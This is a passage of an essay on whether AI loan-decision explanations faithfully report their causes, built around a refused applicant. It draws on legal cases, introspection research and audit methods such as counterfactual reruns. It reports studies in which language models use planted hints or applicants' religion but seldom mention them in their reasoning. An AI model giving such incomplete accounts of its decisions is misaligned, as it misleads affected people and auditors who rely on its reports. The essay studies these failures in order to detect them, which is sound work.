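Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other people rely on the reason, so the court ought to follow it later unless it can point to a relevant difference or a stronger opposing reason. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court held that the state itself discriminates when its courts enforce a private agreement against selling homes to people of certain races. The same reasoning would apply to a court that enforced a racist condition in a will, but the Supreme Court never extended it to such cases. Critics can therefore call the decision unprincipled without knowing what the judges were thinking.

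If the bank's letter to the van buyer is a commitment, it commits the bank to refusing applicants whose payments would leave them with as little money as hers would. To test that, she needs to know how the bank treated other applicants, not what was in the model's trace. If the bank lent to her neighbour at 39 per cent and can't name a relevant difference between them, such as his savings, its stated reason fails, whatever caused the refusal.

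The same letter will often be unacceptable under both accounts. Suppose 100 applicants have ratios near 38 per cent and similar savings, and ten of them mention a church. The model refuses six of those ten and 36 of the other 90, and the bank gives all 42 the same reason. An auditor with no interest in causes would still ask why that reason didn't apply to the 58 who got loans. Likewise, the contradictory pair of loan decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues described would be a broken commitment even if nobody knew that the files differed on religion.

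But the van buyer can't see the other 99 files. The commitment account also helps little when the law forbids a particular cause. Refusing her because of her religion would be unlawful even if the bank could properly have refused her because of her debts, so a court hearing that complaint has to ask what caused the refusal.

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, ask whether explanations of the AI tools that judges use must be faithful or need only be plausible. They argue that law and computer science alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on why people should be able to contest a decision, which might be to correct errors or to treat the person with respect. An unfaithful reason seems bad for both purposes. It can hide an error, and a bank that gives a loan applicant such a reason shows her little respect, because it leads her to argue about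 something that made no difference to the decision.

### What people know about their own reasons

People often can't identify the real causes of their own decisions. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost all denied that it had affected their choice.

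Another experiment in the review is closer to a loan decision. Women read a file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including the applicant's academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Their reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94 for intelligence, −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she would be and 0.11 for how flexible they thought she would be.

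Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings. Their guesses closely matched the participants' reports and were about as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general theories about what usually causes what, and are right when the theory happens to fit. By the standard that researchers now apply to models, the participants showed no privileged access to the causes of their own ratings.

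Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings study, objects that critics of introspection have confused a mental process with its causes. A shopper might be able to observe herself deciding without knowing why she chose as she did. That may well be a good defence of introspection, but the van buyer wants to know what influenced the decision.

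In a later experiment, people defended choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 13 per cent of 354 trials, and in no more than 26 per cent when swaps they mentioned afterwards were included.

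Participants' explanations for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for their real choices. Some cited features that only the swapped face had, so these can't have been reasons for the original choice. A few fitted only the face the participant had first chosen, so the explanations weren't all invented. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found much the same with jam and tea, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches.

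Quick choices between faces are weak evidence about a judge who spends a month writing a judgment, but a loan officer who has to clear thirty files in a morning may be more like the shoppers.

### The double-standard debate

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people demand too much of machines, given how opaque human decisions are. A sentencing judge can tell an offender how much weight she gave his age, but not how her brain arrived at that weight. She may also conceal her real reasons or be unaware of them. Appeals only partly correct these problems, because higher courts are reluctant to overrule a trial judge's discretionary decisions or her view of whether a witness was credible.

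In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords said that AI systems with a substantial impact on someone's life should not be used unless they could fully explain their decisions, even if that delayed the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. They would accept a stricter standard for machines that could become much more accurate and fairer than people.

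They want a machine's explanations to resemble the ones people give each other, which mention the main factors and leave out the inner workings. But they don't think any good justification will do. One of the explanations they recommend tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. That is a claim about how the system behaves, which could be false. The bank therefore couldn't use their argument to defend a letter that left out the church.

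In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021), the philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that a double standard is sometimes justified. They discuss the crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people after a faulty sensor led an automatic system to push the plane's nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and acted on that belief would leave out the design fault, the system's heavy reliance on one sensor. Engineers can inspect and change an algorithm far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people bear more responsibility for what algorithms decide, and should hold algorithms to a higher standard by default.

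They also argue that some systems have no reasons that anyone could put into words. An image classifier may recognise dogs by a combination of pixel values that matches no human concept, so an explanation in terms of its "beliefs" would be made up. This is less obvious for a language model, which generates reasons in ordinary English, but its fluency doesn't show that its computation used the concepts in those reasons.

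The Boeing argument is good, but it mainly supports giving design details to investigators. A more useful argument for the van buyer is that the bank can run the model again without the sentence about the church, whereas it can't make a loan officer forget that sentence. Even if people and machines were equally opaque, it would be reasonable to ask more of the machine because it is much easier to test.

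### Whether judges must mean what they write

In *CZT*, the Singapore court did not think suspected insincerity was normally a ground for looking behind an award. Legal scholars disagree about how much sincerity matters. Schauer describes a widely held view that judges often sense the right result first and then look for law to support it. Judges say that some judgments "will not write", meaning they can't find an adequate legal argument for the result they had in mind. Schauer concludes that scholars have greatly exaggerated the importance of candour.

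His evidence shows that full candour is uncommon, but it may still be important. The evidence also suggests that reasons can constrain a decision they didn't cause, because a judge who can't justify a preferred result in a written opinion may have to choose another.

David Shapiro's "In Defense of Judicial Candor" (1987) argues that statutes and precedents do little to limit judges' power if judges are free to write things about the law that they don't believe. Micah Schwartzman's "Judicial Sincerity" (2008) bases judges' duty to be sincere on legitimacy: a court that exercises power over people owes them a justification that its judges actually accept. Critics answer that some insincerity is useful, for instance in getting several judges to agree on one opinion or the public to accept an unpopular ruling. Richard Fallon's "A Theory of Judicial Candor" (2017) distinguishes a minimum duty,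 which it is seriously wrong for a judge to breach, from ideals that even the best judges don't fully meet.

Sincerity is a lower standard than faithfulness, since the shoppers were probably sincere when they praised the stockings on the right. Altman's *Beyond Candor* (1990) suggests that some mistakes about one's own reasons may even be beneficial. Judges who believe they simply follow the law may behave in ways that protect that belief, and so follow the law more closely than judges with a more accurate view of themselves.

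It is unclear whether a model has beliefs that its text could misrepresent, but a bank can certainly be insincere. A bank that has run the test and knows about the church deceives her if its letter mentions only her debts. If the bank has never run the test, the same letter is an honest guess. A rule that required only sincerity would therefore give banks a reason not to test their models.

### A reason that the record contradicted

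*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the best-known recent American case about a false official reason. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship, saying that the Department of Justice needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The US Supreme Court held that the evidence before him could reasonably support adding the question.

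But the government's own documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure. His staff had looked for another department to request it, and he had approached the Attorney General himself. The Court found, by five votes to four, that the voting-rights explanation appeared contrived, and it sent the decision back to the department. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of requiring officials to give reasons. The government then dropped the question.

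The ruling fits the report account better, because the reason failed even though the evidence could have supported the decision. But it does not require a full report. Roberts said a court can't reject an official's stated reason just because the official may also have had unstated ones. Justice Thomas, dissenting, complained that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. The majority also had unusually good evidence, of a kind that the rule against probing a decision-maker's mind normally keeps out of court. The justices thought the trial judge had initially allowed the search for it too early.

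The comparison is useful even though the bank is not a government department. If an employee had decided to turn away churchgoers and then asked the model for a financial excuse, the letter would be contrived in the same way as Ross's explanation. If both the debts and the church contributed, a letter that mentioned only the debts might be acceptable. The case is hardest if the church made the difference and nobody at the bank knew. A rule against pretexts might not apply, because nobody contrived anything, but the applicant would be just as badly misinformed.

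### What would make a model's reasons binding

Judges' reasons constrain later decisions because lower courts have to follow them, lawyers quote them, and an appeal court can reverse a judge who ignores them. Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that reasons also constrain people outside court. Someone who gives a reason tends to act on it afterwards, partly because others criticise inconsistency.

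Peters cites follow-ups to the photograph experiment, in which people who had defended a swapped face later tended to choose that face again. In a similar study of political opinions, false feedback shifted people's attitudes for at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons. So a reason that was false when someone gave it can become a true account of their later decisions.

Peters argues that AI explanations don't have this effect. He is discussing separate programs that explain an opaque model without changing it. Such a program could wrongly report that a crime-prediction model relied on a prisoner's age rather than ethnicity, and the model would keep relying on ethnicity until somebody noticed. He accepts that people also fail to act on the reasons they give, and he knew of no study that directly compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

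He also infers that people's stated reasons are fairly reliable, because people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency. This inference is weak. The van buyer wouldn't accuse a human loan officer of inconsistency either, because she would never see the neighbour's file.

Unlike the systems Peters discusses, a language model can generate both the decision and the reasons, and its reasons can influence what it generates later in the same conversation. But the bank will probably process the neighbour's application in a new conversation that doesn't include the van buyer's reasons. The model may decide a similar case differently, and the provider may replace it with a new version next month.

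Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude's reasoning before an answer should be continuous with the answer and reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour. This treats a stated reason as a report of what led to the decision. The standard is an aim for training, and the experiments on faithfulness show how far some earlier models were from meeting it. A model that met it perfectly could still refuse the van buyer and approve her neighbour, giving a true reason each time.

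Any commitment therefore has to come from the bank, which could set up a crude system of precedent and appeal. It could store the reasons for every decision and, with each new application, give the model the most similar earlier cases and tell it to follow them or explain the difference. Software could flag results that seem to conflict. An employee with the power to change either result could then decide which was right, and the bank could add her ruling to the stored cases.

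The system would work only if the reasons were specific. Schauer notes that a court may give narrow reasons to keep its freedom in later cases, and a bank has the same motive to be vague. The reason "too little for a bad month" would commit the bank to almost nothing, whereas "less than £400 a month left after rent, food and debts" would commit it to refusing the neighbour too if he had £380 left. If the bank also wrote that limit into its software, the limit would cause later refusals below £400, and the letters would accurately report that cause as well as commit the bank.

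None of this would correct the van buyer's own letter. If the sentence about the church had caused her refusal, the bank could still apply its stated reason consistently by refusing her neighbour too, but she would have no loan and would not know that the sentence had mattered.

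## How to test a model's account and how much weight it can bear

The van buyer may never ask anyone to check her letter, because explanations tend to reassure people. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a 2026 study in which 859 UK adults imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. Cognitive trust, or confidence that the process was reliable, averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

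The researchers think the explanations worked mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. According to the school's description, the study varied the kind of explanation each group received, but not whether it was true. A false explanation might have discouraged appeals just as effectively, since people can feel respected by an explanation they can't check.

The participants also only imagined their loss. In July 2026, the Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* found no study of how AI had affected anyone whose real case went through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system.

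In *Credit where credit is due*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK lenders, asked participants to spot credit decisions that an algorithm had based on incorrect data or flawed logic. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data the algorithm had used helped people challenge flawed logic but made wrong inputs harder to notice. That is a problem for process disclosure, because a list of inputs is supposed to help applicants find errors such as a wrong income figure. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) notes that extra information also made people more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm. The bank therefore can't judge the quality of an explanation by asking customers what they think of it.

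### What a mention is worth

Suppose an auditor has 200 refusals in which the applicant's form mentioned a church, and the mention affected the decision in 100 of them. In those 100, the model gives the church as a reason 25 per cent of the time, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted hints it had used. Assume that the model also gives the church as a reason in 2 per cent of the other 100.

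| | Model mentions the church | Model doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Church affected the decision | 25 | 75 |
| Church had no effect | 2 | 98 |
| Total | 27 | 173 |

If the model mentions the church, the probability that it mattered rises from 50 per cent to 25/27, or about 93 per cent. If the model doesn't mention it, the probability falls only to 75/173, or about 43 per cent. The auditor can therefore learn a lot from an admission but gets little reassurance from an omission. For silence to bring the probability down to 5 per cent, the model would have to mention the church in about 95 per cent of cases where it mattered.

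The result also depends on how often the church affects refusals. If it affected only one refusal in 20, then among 2,000 files the model would mention it in 25 of the 100 affected cases and 38 of the 1,900 others. A mention would then mean a 40 per cent chance that the church mattered, which is a good reason to run a test but not proof. If the trace didn't mention the church, the chance would be about 4 per cent, only slightly less than the 5 per cent before anyone looked at the trace.

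The 2 per cent figure is an assumption, and the calculation is sensitive to it. If the model mentioned the church in 20 per cent of the cases where it had no effect, a mention would raise the probability that the church had an effect from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent. A bank could cause such a high rate of false mentions by telling the model to list every possible influence.

Rates measured on planted hints may not carry over to loans. A note about a Stanford professor's opinion looks out of place in an exam question, but a sentence about church parcels is an ordinary answer to a question on the form. Providers may also have trained newer models on tests like these, which could improve their scores on hints without making them disclose other influences more often. Suppose the mention rate were 12.4 per cent, as Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion in loan decisions. If the bank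 began with a 50 per cent chance that the church mattered, the model's silence would lower it only to 47 per cent. The bank should measure both rates on its own files, which requires finding out by other means when the church mattered.

### Running the loan again

The most direct test is to change the application and run the model again. The bank can start with the factor named in the letter, the van buyer's debts. It could lower her £95 monthly payment to £45 in both the bank statements and the credit report, so that the documents still match. Her ratio would then be 36 per cent. A larger cut would take her below 35 per cent, where the policy permits the loan anyway, so the result would show little about how the model uses its judgment.

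Next the bank restores the £95 and changes something the letter didn't mention, for example by removing the sentence about the church. It runs each version 100 times, each in a new conversation so that the earlier refusal can't influence the result. Suppose the model refuses the original application 70 times, the one with lower payments 52 times, and the one without the church 40 times. Then the letter mentioned one real influence and left out another. The bank can't conclude that the church mattered more than the debts, because lowering a payment by £50 and removing a sentence aren't comparable changes.

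If neither change made any difference, the bank would have to make both at once. Either factor might be enough for a refusal without the other, in which case removing one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

The number of runs matters because each run involves chance. With 20 runs of each version, the same refusal rates would give 14 refusals with the church and 8 without it, a gap that could plausibly be luck. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 3.7 percentage points, the average that Arcuschin and colleagues found for minority religions, the bank would need roughly 2,500 runs of each version.

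Deleting the sentence also removes the church, the charity work and the extra mileage together. The model might have reacted to any of them, and a human loan officer could legitimately worry about mileage. The bank could isolate the effect of religion by changing the church to a community centre and leaving the rest of the sentence alone. If refusals fall as far as they did when the whole sentence was deleted, religion is the likely cause. The bank would also have to check the rest of the file for signs of the church, because a monthly donation in her bank statements would give the model much the same information.

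Deciding which unnamed factors to test is harder. The bank could sensibly start with the grounds the law forbids, then test details that appear in the trace but not in the letter. It could also delete each sentence of the file in turn. If the file has 200 sentences and each test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, about ten sentences that had no effect will seem to matter, so the bank would have to use fresh runs to retest every sentence that seemed to matter.

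Some influences aren't in the applicant's file. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, who had AI models argue real appeal cases before an AI judge and varied which model argued each side. Across 20 configurations, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of cases on average, and more than 90 per cent in the most extreme pairings. A judgment would normally set out the winning argument without mentioning that the other side had a weaker advocate. Suttle points out that a judge ought to be open to persuasion, so measuring the effect of advocacy doesn't establish how large that effect should be.

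### Predicting new decisions from the account

People who have never seen a model's decisions can also help test its account. In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed a test called counterfactual simulatability, in which a reader uses a model's explanation to predict how the model will answer a different question. If the explanation is right about what drives the model, the predictions should be right too.

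The bank could write 40 new loan applications with ratios between 35 and 45 per cent, and mention a church in half of them. One group of readers would predict the decisions from the lending policy alone, and another from the policy and the reasons in the van buyer's letter. Suppose the first group predicts 12 of the 20 decisions correctly in each half, while the second gets 18 right when the application doesn't mention a church but only 12 when it does. The overall score would rise from 24 to 30 out of 40, and a bank that reported only this total would miss the failure that concerns the van buyer, which is that the letter's reasons didn't improve predictions for applications that mention a church.

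The test needs the group without the letter because readers could predict the model's decisions well from common sense alone. The bank should also invent the applications rather than draw them from its archive. If churchgoing applicants in the archive happened to have higher debts, readers could predict their refusals quite well from an account that mentioned only debts, even if the model was reacting to their churchgoing.

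Unlike a simple rerun, this test penalises vagueness. Readers could predict far more from a £400 limit than from "too little for a bad month".

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose building such comparisons into training. Developers usually reward a model for each answer separately. Pres and colleagues want them to reward "self-consistency", meaning that a model's answers to related inputs fit together, and that its descriptions of itself fit what it does. To check a reasoning trace, a developer would find the factors it treats as decisive, change them in the prompt and run the model again. In simplified form, the score for each comparison is

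φ = 1[the account explains the difference between the two outputs] − 1

The bracket equals 1 if the account explains the difference and 0 if it doesn't, so φ is 0 for a success and −1 for a failure. If the bank's model succeeded in 14 of 20 comparisons, its average would be −6/20, or −0.3. Training would push that average towards zero.

This version of the check changes only factors that the trace treated as decisive, so a trace that never mentioned the church could get a perfect score. The wider proposal lets a developer address this by also requiring a decision to stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. Pres and colleagues use the example of a user's stated opinion, which shouldn't alter a factual answer. The bank could treat the church the same way, which would be better for the applicant than an accurate report that the model had counted it against her.

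Training can make a model's account agree with its behaviour by changing either one. Changing the behaviour would help turn a stated reason into a commitment in later cases, but it would also produce a different model from the one that refused the van buyer.

A model could also be perfectly consistent and useless, for example by refusing everyone and saying that it does. Pres and colleagues recognise this kind of risk and suggest combining their method with ordinary helpfulness training. They also cite research in which consistency training made models more inclined to flatter users. Their proposal relies heavily on language models to judge consistency, but the model Zaman and Srivastava used to find mentions of hints was wrong about most of the mentions it reported. An auditor should keep some kinds of change out of the training altogether, because a good score on comparisons the model has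 practised is weak evidence of how it will do on others.

### When to look inside the model

Reruns show whether the church affected the refusals, but not how. To learn how, researchers can use activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another, much as Anthropic's researchers swapped Texas for California. The bank's provider could copy different parts of the activity from a run without the church into a run with it, and see which ones make the refusal less likely.

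Internal measurements could reveal, for instance, that the sentence made the model treat the van buyer's income as less secure. They would be useful to an engineer repairing the model, and to an auditor when a factor runs through so much of the file that nobody can remove it cleanly. They could also help if a model treated artificial test files differently from real ones. The van buyer mostly wants to know whether she would have got the loan without the sentence, and 200 ordinary runs would answer that more directly. If the reruns showed a clear effect and the internal measurements found none, she should trust the reruns, because current methods for reading a model's internal activity capture only part of the computation.

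### Records that make a rerun possible

None of this will work if the bank has kept only the application and the letter. It needs the exact version of the model, since a product with the same name may behave differently after an update. It also needs the instructions, the lending policy as it stood that day, and the text the model received. Software may have misread a scanned payslip before the model processed it, and a rerun from the original payslip could hide the mistake. The bank should also keep the settings for the random draw of each token and record how many times it ran the application. If it ran the model three times and used the only refusal, a record of a single run would be misleading.

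An exact replay would require even more, including the random numbers, software and hardware used to run the model. Counterfactual tests don't need an exact replay because they compare how often the model refuses each version. They require the same model and documents, but the model doesn't have to produce the same words.

The model version is the hardest item to preserve, because the provider may have the only copy. If the provider withdraws the model before the van buyer complains, the bank can test only a successor, whose results would be weak evidence about the decision to refuse her. The bank's contract should require the provider to keep the old version available for as long as an applicant can sue.

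If an employee asks the model to explain the refusal, the bank should keep the question as well as the reply, because "Why was this application refused?" and "Explain how her debts justified the refusal" will probably produce different accounts.

According to Mondaq, Canada's directive on automated decisions already requires most federal departments to document the decisions that automated systems make or assist, and to give people a meaningful explanation. But a department could document a decision without keeping what an auditor would need to run it again for a counterfactual test.

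### Machine output as evidence in court

Courts face the same problem when someone offers AI output as evidence. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. But a party that offers AI output without an expert usually has to show only that the output is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), and the judge may never hold a hearing on whether it is reliable.

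Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for experts to this kind of output, but it is not in force and may never be. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and that the judiciary's Standing Committee sent the rule back for revision and further study in June 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at an October hearing struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

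The latest draft is still a useful guide to what a careful court might ask. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that a party would ordinarily need an expert to show how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft note tells judges to consider whether those tests resemble the case at hand, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable, though studies showing a low error rate could justify a different finding.

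Suppose the van buyer sues for religious discrimination, and the bank offers the model's statement that religion played no part. Under the draft, the bank would have to show how often such denials are right on similar loan files, however fluent this one is. It could find that out only by running counterfactual tests, and the results of those tests on her own application would be better evidence than the denial.

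Furman's committee also worries that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Her lawyer could type questions to a language model, but the replies would also need checking. The draft note suggests that an opponent might instead point to earlier inconsistencies. The lawyer could do this if the same application produced 70 refusals and 30 approvals.

Ontario's draft rules focus more on how someone obtained the output. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a court could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to provide evidence of reliability. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind the rules, says that asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues would produce a materially different answer from asking it to compare the worker's lack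 of productivity. Prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, so parties would not automatically have to disclose them, but a judge could refuse to admit the evidence if they didn't.

A recent Texas case shows why a court would want to see an expert's AI prompts. An engineer who testified for the manufacturer 3M had used ChatGPT to prepare his report, and his side handed over about 350 pages of the conversation during his deposition. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) quotes him asking it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury put 30 per cent of the fault on 3M. In a separate federal case, a magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over its expert's prompts because they were part of her method, but the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

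Strict rules on reliability could also hurt the van buyer. If her trace did mention the church, the bank might object that she had no expert to show the trace was reliable. Critics of Rule 707 already fear that the rule would favour parties who can afford experts. A court could reduce this problem by treating the mention as grounds to order reruns at the bank's expense. If the bank had kept no usable records, the court could hold that against the bank rather than her.
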